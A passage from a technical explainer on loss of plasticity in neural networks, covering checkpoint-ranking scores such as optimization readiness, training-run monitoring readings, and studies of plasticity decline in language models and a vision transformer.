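| Readiness | 4 | 200 |
| Curvature β | 2 | 100 |
| Guaranteed gain at the best step, OR/(2β) | 1 | 1 |
| Actual gain at η = 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.19 |
| Actual gain at η = 0.03 | 0.12 | −3 |

Both networks can remove nearly all of their remaining loss in one step if each uses its best step size, yet the unbalanced network's readiness is 50 times higher. The score ranks the two correctly at a step size of 0.001 but wrongly at 0.03, where the unbalanced network's loss quadruples.

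Larger networks also learn differently after a rescaling of this kind. In *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) multiplied the incoming weights of a quarter of the hidden units by a factor and divided their outgoing weights by the same factor, which left the function unchanged. They then trained copies of the original and rescaled networks for 100 updates on new tasks. With a factor of ½, the rescaled copies learned slightly differently from the original copies, and with a factor of ⅛ the difference was about seven times larger.

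When every checkpoint takes the same small step, reliability matters less than the formula suggests. In step 3 of the proof, R appears only in the correction term, which is negligible if η is far below R/β. For example, with β = 10 and η = 0.001, a checkpoint with S = 1.2 and R = 0.1 has a guaranteed gain of 0.00114, while one with S = 1 and R = 0.5 has a guaranteed gain of 0.00099, although its readiness is four times as high.

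### Ranking 161 checkpoints

Wang and colleagues' main test uses two benchmarks, with 20 training sequences each. In Slowly-Changing Regression, each input is a list of bits. Some bits stay the same for 1,000 examples, then one of them flips and a new task begins. The other bits are random for every example, and a fixed network of threshold units generates the targets. The learner has two hidden layers of five units and goes through 1,000 tasks. In Permuted MNIST, the shuffled-pixel benchmark, the learner has three hidden layers of 100 units and goes through 800 tasks of 10,000 images.

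The researchers trained both networks with Adam, one example at a time, and saved a checkpoint every five tasks. This gave 201 checkpoints per regression run and 161 per MNIST run. They measured the gains on 30 held-out tasks for regression and 10 for MNIST.

They score each signal by its pairwise ranking accuracy, which is the fraction of checkpoint pairs from a run where the checkpoint with the higher signal also has the higher k-step gain on the held-out task. They leave out pairs with equal gains. One MNIST run has 12,880 pairs. The table gives the accuracies for 1 and 100 steps.

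| Signal | Regression, k = 1 | Regression, k = 100 | MNIST, k = 1 | MNIST, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 0.987 | 0.977 | 0.906 | 0.899 |
| Entropy-based rank of the features | 0.698 | 0.704 | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| 99% rank of the features | 0.689 | 0.694 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| 99% rank of K | 0.765 | 0.779 | not measured | not measured |
| 99% rank of the Hessian | 0.734 | 0.746 | 0.821 | 0.717 |
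| Fraction of active units | 0.671 | 0.679 | 0.346 | 0.391 |

Readiness was the best predictor in every column, by a wide margin on regression and a small one on MNIST. At 100 steps on MNIST, the entropy-based rank of the features came within three percentage points of it, even though the rank does not use the labels. The counterexample proves that feature rank can fail, but this result suggests that it rarely fails so badly in ordinary training. The Hessian rank was computed exactly for the regression network but estimated from 128 examples' gradients for MNIST, where its accuracy fell by about ten points between 1 and 100 steps.

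This scoring counts a pair with equal signals as an error, which puts signals that take few values at a disadvantage. The last hidden layer of the regression network has five units, so the 99% rank of its features can take only a few values and many pairs must tie. If a signal took five values equally often, about a fifth of all pairs would tie, and ordering every other pair correctly would score only 0.8. These ties may explain some of the large gap between readiness and the ranks on regression.

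### What a score below one half means

A signal that ordered pairs at random, without ties, would score 0.5. A score well below 0.5 means that the signal is informative but usually orders pairs in reverse. The fraction of active units (those with a dormant score of at least 0.1) scored 0.346 on MNIST, so in roughly two thirds of pairs the checkpoint with more active units had the smaller gain.

Reversing the sign would raise accuracy to about 0.65 on MNIST but lower it to 0.33 or less on regression, so anyone using the signal would have to know in advance which kind of network they had. Lyle and colleagues found the same change of sign for inactive units in their 128 agents, but from far fewer comparisons.

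Wang and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but it may come from the early part of training. The gain on held-out tasks was low in a new network and rose steeply over the first tasks, probably because of transfer. A new network usually has nearly all its units active, so if units went dormant while the gain was rising, fewer active units would go with more learning. The active fraction can also fall because a few units grow very large, which raises the layer's average and lowers the other units' scores. Plotting the gain against the active fraction separately for the rising and declining parts of the run would show whether transfer is responsible.

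### How hard the test was

At a very small step size η, one step lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², so the one-step gain is close to ηS by definition. Wang and colleagues measured all gains with a step size of 0.001, so any score that contains S should rank one-step gains well. The accuracy at 100 steps is a harder test. But each MNIST task consisted of 10,000 Adam updates at a learning rate of 0.003, so 100 plain steps at 0.001 cover only the beginning of training on a real task.

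The probes also use plain gradient descent on networks trained with Adam. This favours a score based on the gradient's length, which has little effect on Adam's updates. A checkpoint with tiny but consistent gradients would have low readiness but might still learn at a normal pace under Adam.

Pairs of checkpoints from far apart in a run may be easy to rank. If the gain on MNIST peaked at the 11th of the 161 checkpoints and fell steadily afterwards, the rule "the earlier checkpoint learns better" would correctly rank every pair from the peak onward, or 88% of all pairs, without any measurement. The real curves are noisier, but an accuracy of 0.906 is less impressive if checkpoint age alone does nearly as well.

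The networks are very small, with 10 and 300 hidden units, and both benchmarks are supervised. Wang and colleagues propose testing reinforcement learning and larger networks next.

### Taking the steps instead

Computing readiness requires labelled examples from the new task. With those examples, one could also train a copy of the checkpoint and measure the gain directly, so readiness is useful only if it takes much less compute or reveals something the gain doesn't.

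Wang and colleagues measure readiness using the gradient on 10,000 examples and on 128 mini-batches of four, for a total of 10,512 example gradients. Their 100-step gain takes 51,200 example gradients, plus the loss on all 10,000 examples for each of 128 copies of the network. If a gradient takes about three times as much compute as a forward pass, measuring the gain takes about 46 times as much compute as measuring readiness.

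Most of that difference comes from the 128 copies, which a practical check doesn't need. Training a single copy for 100 steps and computing the loss before and after takes about a third less compute than readiness, but the result is noisier than with 128 copies. Hofmann and Mäder measured this noise by repeating their 100-update probe with different mini-batches and calculating the share of the variation in its results that came from real differences between checkpoints. For new tasks that resembled the current one, the share was above 99% with a single run. For tasks that nearly contradicted the current one, it was 78% with a single run and 94% for the average of three. Three copies would take about 1.4 times as much compute as readiness.

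Wang and colleagues also estimated readiness from as few as 10 examples on regression and 100 on MNIST, using 16 mini-batches of one example each. On regression it remained the best signal, even though the others used all 10,000 examples. On MNIST its accuracy fell, especially at large k, and could drop below that of the feature ranks, but it still beat every signal computed from the same small amount of data.

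For a large network, estimating S and R from eight mini-batches takes eight backward passes. The same compute would train a copy of the checkpoint for eight steps, so readiness saves compute only if a training probe would need more steps than that. A fair test would compare, at equal compute, how well readiness and a 10-step gain rank checkpoints by their 100-step gain.

Readiness also has the advantage of not requiring a second copy of the network in memory or a choice of step size. Its two factors are useful separately, because a low R suggests using a larger batch, while a low S means that the gradient is small compared with the loss, which a larger batch would not change.

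### Doing without the new labels

The labels of the next task are often unavailable when someone has to choose a checkpoint. *Local Redundancy* proposes a score that doesn't need them. The score is the average squared length of the gradient on artificial images of random rectangles and circles, with each label drawn at random from the network's own predicted probabilities. The network never trains on these images. The paper proves that, for very small steps, this score is a lower bound on how many different labellings a single gradient step could move the network towards.

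The score is closely related to the Hessian. If there are two classes and the network predicts one with probability p, drawing labels from the network's own predictions gives an average squared error of p(1 − p), which is also the curvature of the cross-entropy loss. The squared gradient length of one example, averaged over such labels, equals the sum of the eigenvalues of JᵀCJ, the main part of the Hessian. A network that is very confident about the artificial images therefore has a low score, regardless of its other abilities.

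The local redundancy score predicted later accuracy better than other label-free signals, but only weakly. The paper trained a convolutional network with 5.5 million parameters on the two-class ImageNet tasks and correlated each signal with accuracy on the next ten tasks, after removing the effect of the task number. The correlation was 0.089 for local redundancy, 0.073 for the distance from the initial parameters, 0.046 for the weight norm and 0.034 for the fraction of dormant units. Even the best signal accounts for less than 1% of the remaining variation in accuracy. Random differences in difficulty between tasks probably hide part of the relationship.

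A second experiment used the score to choose the checkpoint at which to switch a network to new data. The network learned to forecast readings from one electricity transformer station, then continued training on data from another. The table shows the final validation loss for several ways of choosing the checkpoint, averaged over 120 random seeds.

| Choice of checkpoint | Loss after further training |
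|---|---|
| Best after retraining only the last layer on the new data | 0.1918 |
| Highest local redundancy | 0.1937 |
| Lowest validation loss on the old data | 0.1952 |
| Fewest dormant units | 0.1960 |
| Smallest weight norm | 0.1968 |
| New network, no earlier training | 0.2168 |

Local redundancy beat the usual choice by 0.0015, about three standard errors. Retraining the last layer for one epoch, itself a short probe with the new labels, beat local redundancy by a little more. Choosing the checkpoint with the fewest dormant units did no better than the usual choice. According to the paper, its bound may also be looser for some checkpoints than for others, which could make the ranking wrong. Readiness has the same weakness because of β.

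Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, also use a signal that depends on the next task, but they measure only the last layer. In a language model, this layer is a matrix w that turns the final hidden vector into one score per token (a word or part of a word). The layers below receive wᵀe, where e is the list of errors in the predicted probabilities, so the squared length of wᵀe measures how much of the error signal gets through. If the rows of w for two tokens became identical, an error that should raise one token's score and lower the other's would cancel, and the layers below would learn nothing from it.

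During long training, this transmission deteriorated along with the model's ability to learn. Restoring the last layer recovered part of the lost plasticity, and it helped more where transmission had fallen further. However, transmission reflects only one way that learning can fail. In the regression counterexample, the output weights are zero, so nothing reaches the hidden layer. This is also true of the random network, yet it learns the task in one step by changing its output weights.

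### Does the training history add anything?

All these scores use only the current checkpoint, but two networks with similar scores might still learn differently because of their past training. Hofmann and Mäder tested whether a record of that training improves the prediction. They trained 36 small networks on sequences of 12 tasks. Some sequences repeated three tasks, some had a new task each time, and some alternated between nearly opposite tasks. All the networks then trained on the same final task. At four points during that task, the researchers trained a copy of each network on new tasks for 100 updates and recorded the average reduction in loss.

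One model predicted this reduction from 748 measurements of the checkpoint, including its loss on the new task, its gradients, its ranks and the effect of one trial update. Adding a compact summary of the training history made the error 21% larger on the six networks set aside for testing. A more flexible model of the history did about as badly, mainly because it overfitted the 24 networks used to build it.

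Six test networks are too few to rule out a small benefit from history. Hofmann and Mäder calculate that reliably detecting a 10% improvement would take about 200 to 280 test networks. The model without history also predicted poorly. Its typical error on the test networks was 1.33, after the reductions were scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 on the 24 networks. On data with the same spread, always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. The experiment therefore gives no sign that history helps, and it doesn't show that a long list of measurements predicts learning well.

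History did help with a more distant target, the error at the end of training, in a separate experiment with 1,560 small networks. After 12 of up to 240 epochs, a model using the history forecast this final error with 30% lower error than the current validation error did. After 48 epochs there was no clear difference. The researchers suggest that history is useful while the current state doesn't yet predict the outcome well, an interpretation they formed only after seeing the results.

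## Monitoring a training run, with language models as the test case

Someone training a network can repeat the same measurements during the run to see how they change. The results are comparable only if the measurement data and settings stay the same, so both need to be chosen before training starts.

### Fixed data and a fresh network

Monitoring needs three sets of data that the main run never trains on:

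- **Inputs without labels**, for counting dead and dormant units. They should resemble later tasks as well as the current one, because a unit that is silent on today's data may respond to tomorrow's. About 1,000 independent inputs are usually enough. In a language model, neighbouring tokens resemble one another, so the number of separate texts matters more than the number of tokens.
- **Labelled examples of a task like the next one**, for gradient noise and curvature. If nobody knows the next task, random targets can stand in for it.
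- **Training and validation examples for a probe task.**

A fresh network of the same architecture shows what normal readings look like. Dead units need counting only once in each of three or four untrained networks with different random initialisations, because their weights don't change. Gradient noise and curvature depend on the loss, so the fresh network should first train to the loss at which the running network was measured. Each reading should cover one layer and be recorded with the loss, learning rate and batch size.

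### What to record and when

Every few hundred steps, the log should record the quantities that training already computes, plus the number of dormant units at two thresholds, such as τ = 0 and τ = 0.1. It helps to save a checkpoint with the optimiser's state before each task change, so that the change can be replayed later under other settings. Measurements that need labels are taken twice on each new task, before the first step and when the loss has fallen to that of a uniform guess. Probes and full Hessian measurements can be run about every tenth task, or when a reading drifts from its value in a freshly initialised network.

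In the table, a gradient takes about as much compute as three forward passes, and a Hessian-vector product takes as much as two or three gradients.

| Reading | Fixed data | Compute per reading | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, learning rate, lengths of weights, gradient and update | None | None beyond training | Every few hundred steps, and every step just after a task change |
| Dead and dormant units | Inputs | One forward pass over the set | Every few hundred steps |
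| Critical sharpness (explained below) | Labelled examples | One gradient and 5–6 forward passes | Each task change |
| Gradient signal-to-noise ratio | Labelled examples | 8 gradients | Each task change |
| Hessian rank, estimated from gradients | 128 labelled examples | 128 single-example gradients | Each task change |
| λ₁ by power iteration | Labelled examples | Up to 100 Hessian-vector products | Rarely |
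| Density of Hessian eigenvalues | Labelled examples | One Hessian-vector product per Lanczos step, for each random vector | Rarely |
| Probe | Probe task | One gradient per step, for 100 to 10,000 steps | Rarely |

Most of these readings add little compute to a run. A forward pass every 500 steps adds less than 0.1%, and so do eight gradients every 10,000 steps. Power iteration every 50,000 steps adds about half a percent. A probe of 1,000 steps every 10,000 steps adds 10%, so it helps to have other readings between probes.

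### Curvature without Hessian-vector products

Hessian-vector products are hard to use with large language models because their fast attention code often doesn't implement second derivatives, and power iteration can need hundreds of products. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* avoids both problems by measuring critical sharpness instead. Critical sharpness is 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the update that training has already computed would raise the loss. The search for η_c doubles or halves the learning rate until it brackets η_c, then narrows the bracket to within about 6%.

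For a quadratic loss and plain gradient descent, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the share of the gradient's squared length in each direction, so it can't exceed λ₁. If the eigenvalues are 20 and 1 and the gradient is split equally between the two directions, critical sharpness is 10.5, and one step lowers the loss at any learning rate below 2/10.5, or about 0.19. Repeated steps would still diverge in the steep direction at learning rates above 2/20, or 0.1. Because critical sharpness describes only the next step, it can rise later than λ₁. In a small image classifier trained on full batches, λ₁ climbed steadily from early in training, while critical sharpness stayed almost flat and then jumped to the stability limit.

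The link between sharpness and the learning rate also holds at scale. The paper measured critical sharpness in saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. It dropped early, then rose for the rest of pretraining while the schedule lowered the learning rate towards a tenth of its peak. A rise in sharpness late in pretraining is therefore normal.

### Stale averages after a task change

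Some events move several readings at once. One is the Adam collapse from the random-label experiment, in which the average of squared gradients lags behind a sudden change of labels. If the old gradients were negligible and the new ones hold steady, the size of the update relative to the learning rate depends on the number of steps since the change:

| Decay rate for squared gradients | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
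|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 (default) | 3.2 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A log with one entry every 500 steps would miss the peak in update size and show only the resulting jump in the number of dead units. Recording the update size at each of the first hundred steps would show the cause.

The lag also distorts the effective step size η/√v̂ and the rescaled λ₁. Both are computed by dividing by the square root of the stale average, so both can look enormous at the moment of the change.

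Lyle and colleagues' remedy included a larger constant in Adam's denominator, 0.001 under the square root, which keeps the denominator from falling below about 0.03. Parameters with much smaller gradients then take steps in proportion to their gradients, as in plain gradient descent, so the gradient's length matters again for them. Comparing two runs therefore requires knowing this constant as well as the learning rate.

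### Weight growth under layer normalisation

Weight growth also changes several readings, but slowly. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, start from a layer whose output goes straight into a normalisation. Multiplying all its weights θ by c leaves the function unchanged, so f(cθ) = f(θ). Differentiating both sides shows that the gradient at cθ is c times smaller than at θ. The weight vector is also c times longer, so a step of a given length turns it less. They therefore define an effective learning rate relative to the length of the weights:

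- η/‖θ‖² for plain gradient descent
- η/‖θ‖ for updates whose length doesn't depend on the gradient's, which is roughly true of Adam

If the layer's weights double, its gradient becomes half as long. The layer's λ₁ falls to a quarter, but only to half after Adam's rescaling. No unit dies, and the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same because signal and noise shrink together. Under Adam, the layer now learns as if its learning rate were half as large.

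In one experiment, researchers trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images with random labels and changed the labels 500 times. The weights grew with or without layer normalisation, but the gradients of the network's outputs grew without it and shrank sharply with it. Accuracy on later tasks fell in both networks, so neither a rising nor a falling gradient is a warning sign by itself. Restoring the normalised network's weights to their initial length after every task, which doesn't change its predictions, kept it learning as well as a fresh network.

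A shrinking effective learning rate can help training. Holding it constant in Rainbow, an agent that plays Atari games, often made the agent perform worse. Adding an explicit schedule that lowered the learning rate closed the gap, and in several games the agent did better than the original. Weight growth can therefore act as a useful schedule within one long task, but it causes harm when a new task starts and the rate is still low.

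Layer normalisation may also allow a dead unit to recover. If it comes just before the ReLU, each unit's input affects all the normalised values, so a dead unit's weights get a small gradient through the other units, and Adam enlarges that gradient. If normalisation comes after the ReLU, a dead unit still gets no gradient.

### Reading the signals together

The table lists common combinations of readings. Each check changes one thing on a copy of the checkpoint or takes one more measurement.

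| Readings | Likely meaning | Check |
|---|---|---|
| More units output exactly zero in one layer, and their incoming weights get no gradient | Dead units | Reinitialise those units and repeat the probe |
| The dormant count rises at τ = 0.1 but not at τ = 0 | A few units have grown very large, or many have weakened | Plot mean activations without dividing by the layer's average |
| Unit counts are steady, but the signal-to-noise ratio is far below the fresh network's at the same loss | Noise dominates the updates | Repeat the probe with a larger batch |
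| Sharpness is near the optimiser's stability limit, and the loss jumps up and down | Steps are too long | Repeat the probe with half the learning rate |
| Sharpness rises as the learning rate falls | Normal effect of the schedule | See whether their product stays constant |
| λ₁ is steady, but the ε-rank is far below the fresh network's | Curvature has vanished in most directions | Measure again when the loss equals that of a uniform guess |
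| In a network with normalisation, weights grow while gradients and λ₁ shrink | The effective learning rate has fallen | Restore the weights to their initial length and repeat the probe |
| Updates are several times the learning rate, then dead units jump | Adam's averages are stale | Replay the task change with a reset optimiser |
| All readings look normal, but the probe gets worse | The cause lies elsewhere | Look for duplicate units, units that have become linear, and faulty attention heads |
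| Readings look bad, but the probe matches the fresh network | No loss of trainability yet | Keep training and probe more often |

The best time to count dead units is at the end of a task, after the temporary jump in their number has passed. Lyle and colleagues studied convolutional networks with several activation functions and saw similar jumps in the number of units that act as linear functions.

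### Eight languages in a cycle

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), researchers at the AI company Zyphra, ran an experiment that follows much of this procedure in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained eight GPT-style transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, before starting again with English, for up to 48 cycles.

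After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, then discarded the copy. They chose Vietnamese because it is only distantly related to the other languages. They scored each copy by the area under its validation-loss curve, so a lower score means faster learning. They reset the optimiser and warmed up the learning rate at the start of every task, so the decline they measured comes from the weights, not from stale optimiser averages.

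Every model eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly than it had earlier. The 5M and 12M models got worse right after the first cycle. The larger models improved at first, the 53M model by 0.5% and the 314M model by more than 1.5%, probably because they had learned something useful from the other languages. Each model is compared with itself after its first cycle, so a worse score doesn't show that a fresh model would have learned faster.

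The timing of the probe can hide effects this small. The 27M model scored 2.65 on Vietnamese right after English and 2.70 right after Japanese. That gap of about 2% is larger than the 314M model's reported improvement of just over 1.5%. To find when each model began to decline, the researchers therefore added probes only after Chinese, German and Russian, which help with Vietnamese to a similar degree. They smoothed the curve over three probes and took its lowest point as the onset of the decline.

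### How the onset grows with model size

The onsets fit a power law, T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83, where T is the number of tasks and P is the number of parameters outside the embedding table.

| Model | Parameters including embeddings | Measured onset (tasks) | Onset from the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5M | 54M | 6 | 4 |
| 12M | 81M | 6 | 9 |
| 27M | 116M | 16 | 19 |
| 39M | 138M | 18 | 25 |
| 53M | 162M | 54 | 32 |
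| 83M | 211M | 54 | 46 |
| 106M | 244M | 62 | 56 |
| 314M | 512M | 118 | 138 |

An exponent below 1 means that doubling a model's size less than doubles the time before it declines. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale alone won't prevent the decline. The evidence that size delays the decline is strong, but the evidence for an exponent below 1 is weaker. With eight models and a standard error of 0.10, the exponent's 95% interval runs from about 0.58 to 1.08, which includes proportional growth. The onset also triples between the 39M and 53M models, which doesn't fit any smooth law.

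The exponent depends on leaving out the embedding table, which holds most of the parameters in all but the largest model. Fitting the same onsets to the total number of parameters gives an exponent of about 1.5, which would mean that the onset time grows faster than model size. Leaving the table out is reasonable because its size depends mostly on the vocabulary and it makes up a small share of a very large model, but the choice affects the result for models as small as these.

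The law predicts that a model with 1 billion parameters would start to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that this agrees with an earlier study by Springer and colleagues. In that study, 1-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, while 7-billion-parameter models showed no consistent decline at 2 trillion. OLMo-2 7B was pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, less than half its predicted onset. Zyphra's own summary, *Plasticity Loss in Continual Learning*, adds that these onsets generally come later than the amount of training that makes the best use of compute. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a 1-billion-parameter model would stop at 20 billion tokens, a ninetieth of its predicted onset.

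### Loss of plasticity without a change of task

The researchers also trained the 5M, 12M and 27M models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these models also got worse at learning Vietnamese. The 27M model took 475 billion tokens of the mixture to become slower at learning Vietnamese than at its first probe, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. The models therefore lose plasticity even without task changes, though task changes may make this happen sooner.

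In an earlier study by Lyle and colleagues (2024), a network lost little plasticity when 1% of its images received new random labels at a time, but changing 10% at a time sped up the decline considerably. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* found the same pattern with labels and ciphers. Both studies used much less data than the Zyphra runs, so slow losses may not have had time to appear. Ordinary pretraining has no task boundaries, so the readings from the first table should be scheduled by token count.

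Repeated text may have added to the decline in the later parts of the Zyphra curves. Each language had 100 billion training tokens, enough for 20 cycles of fresh text, so models trained for 48 cycles must have seen some text again. Repetition is unlikely to explain the measured onsets, which all came before the end of the 15th cycle.

### What the dormant count showed

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues counted dormant units at the end of each cycle on 256 Vietnamese sequences of 2,048 tokens, using the normalised score described earlier with a threshold of 0.01. In the 53M model, more than 95% of the units in the eighth of nine layers were dormant. In the 106M model, nearly 80% of the units in the tenth of eleven layers were dormant. All the layers in a model have the same width, so the 53M model's eighth layer adds only about 11 percentage points to the network-wide average, which on its own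 would look like mild, scattered dormancy.

The 12M model's results contradict the idea that dormancy explains the loss. It declined the most of the three models examined in detail, and it kept getting worse after the fifth cycle even though its share of dormant units did not rise.

Dormancy also means something different in these models than in a ReLU network. They use GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that multiplies the weighted sum z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At z = −3, the output is −0.004 and the slope is −0.012, so the unit is almost silent, but its weights still get a small gradient, which Adam enlarges. At z = 0.01, the output is only 0.005, but the slope is about 0.5. A unit whose weighted sum always stays that close to zero may count as dormant even though it gets a sizable gradient, and its weakness is that it acts almost as a linear function.

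Because the count compares each unit's activation with the layer's average, a unit can fall below the threshold without its own activation shrinking. If 95% of a layer's units have less than 1% of the average activation, the other 5% must average about 20 times the layer's average. Either most units' activations have shrunk or those of about 140 units have grown very large. Plotting the activations without the normalisation, or counting units by gradient, would show which happened. The researchers treat the count as a sign that some units contribute little, but they don't claim that those units can't learn.

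### Weights and attention heads

The average size of the parameters didn't track the loss either. In the 106M model, it fell steadily from the eighth to the twentieth cycle while the model was getting worse. In the 53M model, it rose during the first seven cycles while learning improved. The average covers all layers, so it could hide growth in one of them. The effective learning rate from the previous subsections also applies only loosely here. These transformers normalise the input to each block but not the input to the GELU, so growth in the weights just before the GELU changes the function the network computes.

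The researchers also monitored attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens to use. For each head, they computed the entropy of its attention weights, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of attention on token i. The entropy is high if the head spreads its attention evenly and low if it concentrates on a few tokens. They called a head lazy if its average entropy was above 90% of the maximum and collapsed if it was below 10%. The 10% threshold is about 0.69, the entropy of a head that splits its attention equally between two tokens.

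Heads throughout the first layer of the 12M model increasingly collapsed, and those throughout the eleventh layer of the 106M model became lazy after a few cycles. But the trends differed between models. The share of collapsed heads rose in the 53M model and fell in the 106M model, and the share of lazy heads rose before the decline began in the 106M model but after it began in the 12M model. Only the probe detected the decline in every model.

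The study did not measure gradient noise or the Hessian, so it can't show whether the signal-to-noise ratio or sharpness would have tracked the 12M model's decline. Both measurements would have required little extra compute. A probe takes 9,537 training steps, and computing eight extra gradients on Vietnamese text would have added less than 0.1% to that. A follow-up could take both measurements after every cycle and compare them with those of a fresh model at the same loss.

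### Why validation loss is not a substitute

Teams that pretrain language models usually monitor the loss on held-out pretraining text. Han, Bordt and colleagues tested whether that loss identifies the model that will learn best later (*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, 2026). They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters, changing only the weight decay, and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks covering reasoning, language understanding and safety.

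The lowest pretraining loss and the best fine-tuned model often came from different weight decay values. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the usual value of 0.1 gave the lowest validation loss, but 0.3 gave the best reasoning after fine-tuning. With 20 tokens per parameter, the best values were 0.6 for validation loss and 1.0 for reasoning. Only the 4-billion-parameter model did best on both measures with the same value, 1.0. The Zyphra models all used 0.1, so a higher value might have delayed their decline.

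Han and colleagues measure plasticity by performance after fine-tuning, which is also higher when a model starts with more useful features. They found that higher weight decay made the models' internal representations easier to separate into classes, which may be enough to explain the gain. Their 1-billion-parameter models also saw at most 140 billion tokens, far fewer than the 1.8 trillion at which the Zyphra law predicts a decline. The results show that validation loss is a poor way to choose a model for further training, but not that weight decay prevents the slow loss of plasticity that the Vietnamese probe detected.

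### A vision transformer, layer by layer

Sun and colleagues measured each part of a 12-block vision transformer as it trained on 200 tasks, each with five CIFAR-100 classes. Its average accuracy was 0.59, 14.9% below that of a network whose weights and optimiser they reset at every task. Because the reset network learns the same tasks, this baseline controls for task difficulty, unlike the first-cycle baseline in the Zyphra study.

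In the deep blocks, the weights grew faster and the effective rank (an entropy-based count of the directions in use) shrank, while the shallow blocks stayed fairly stable. The feed-forward layers had lower effective rank and faster weight growth than the attention layers at every depth. Within attention, the value matrix, which determines what each token passes on, was less stable than the query and key matrices, which determine where attention goes.

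Knowing which blocks had the worst readings wasn't enough to decide where to intervene. Freezing the first 11 blocks, including the stable shallow ones, gave better accuracy than training the whole network. Sun and colleagues suggest that constant updates pull the early layers between conflicting tasks, which harms the layers above. But their own optimiser, ARROW, did as well when applied only to the last attention block (64.2%) as when applied to all of them (64.0%). ARROW takes smaller steps in directions where recent gradients have been large and relatively larger steps elsewhere.

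They compared ARROW with other remedies on shorter sequences. The table gives average accuracy in percent for two of them.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | ImageNet-R, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.2 | 28.2 |
| Resetting little-used units | 57.4 | 27.3 |
| Normalisation with weights held at constant length | 58.6 | 28.2 |
| TRAC, which adapts the step size | 63.6 | 28.0 |
| ARROW | 64.2 | 37.2 |

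Holding the weights at a constant length helped little, so a falling effective learning rate was probably not the main problem in this network. Adapting the step size helped a lot on CIFAR-100 and not at all on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, cartoons and other renderings of objects. The gains may also have little to do with plasticity. The network has little time to lose plasticity over ten tasks, and a better optimiser would raise the average accuracy even if the network lost none. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that average accuracy is not a fully objective measure when methods start from different levels. Training a fresh network on every task with each optimiser would show whether the gains come from better optimisation or from preserved plasticity.
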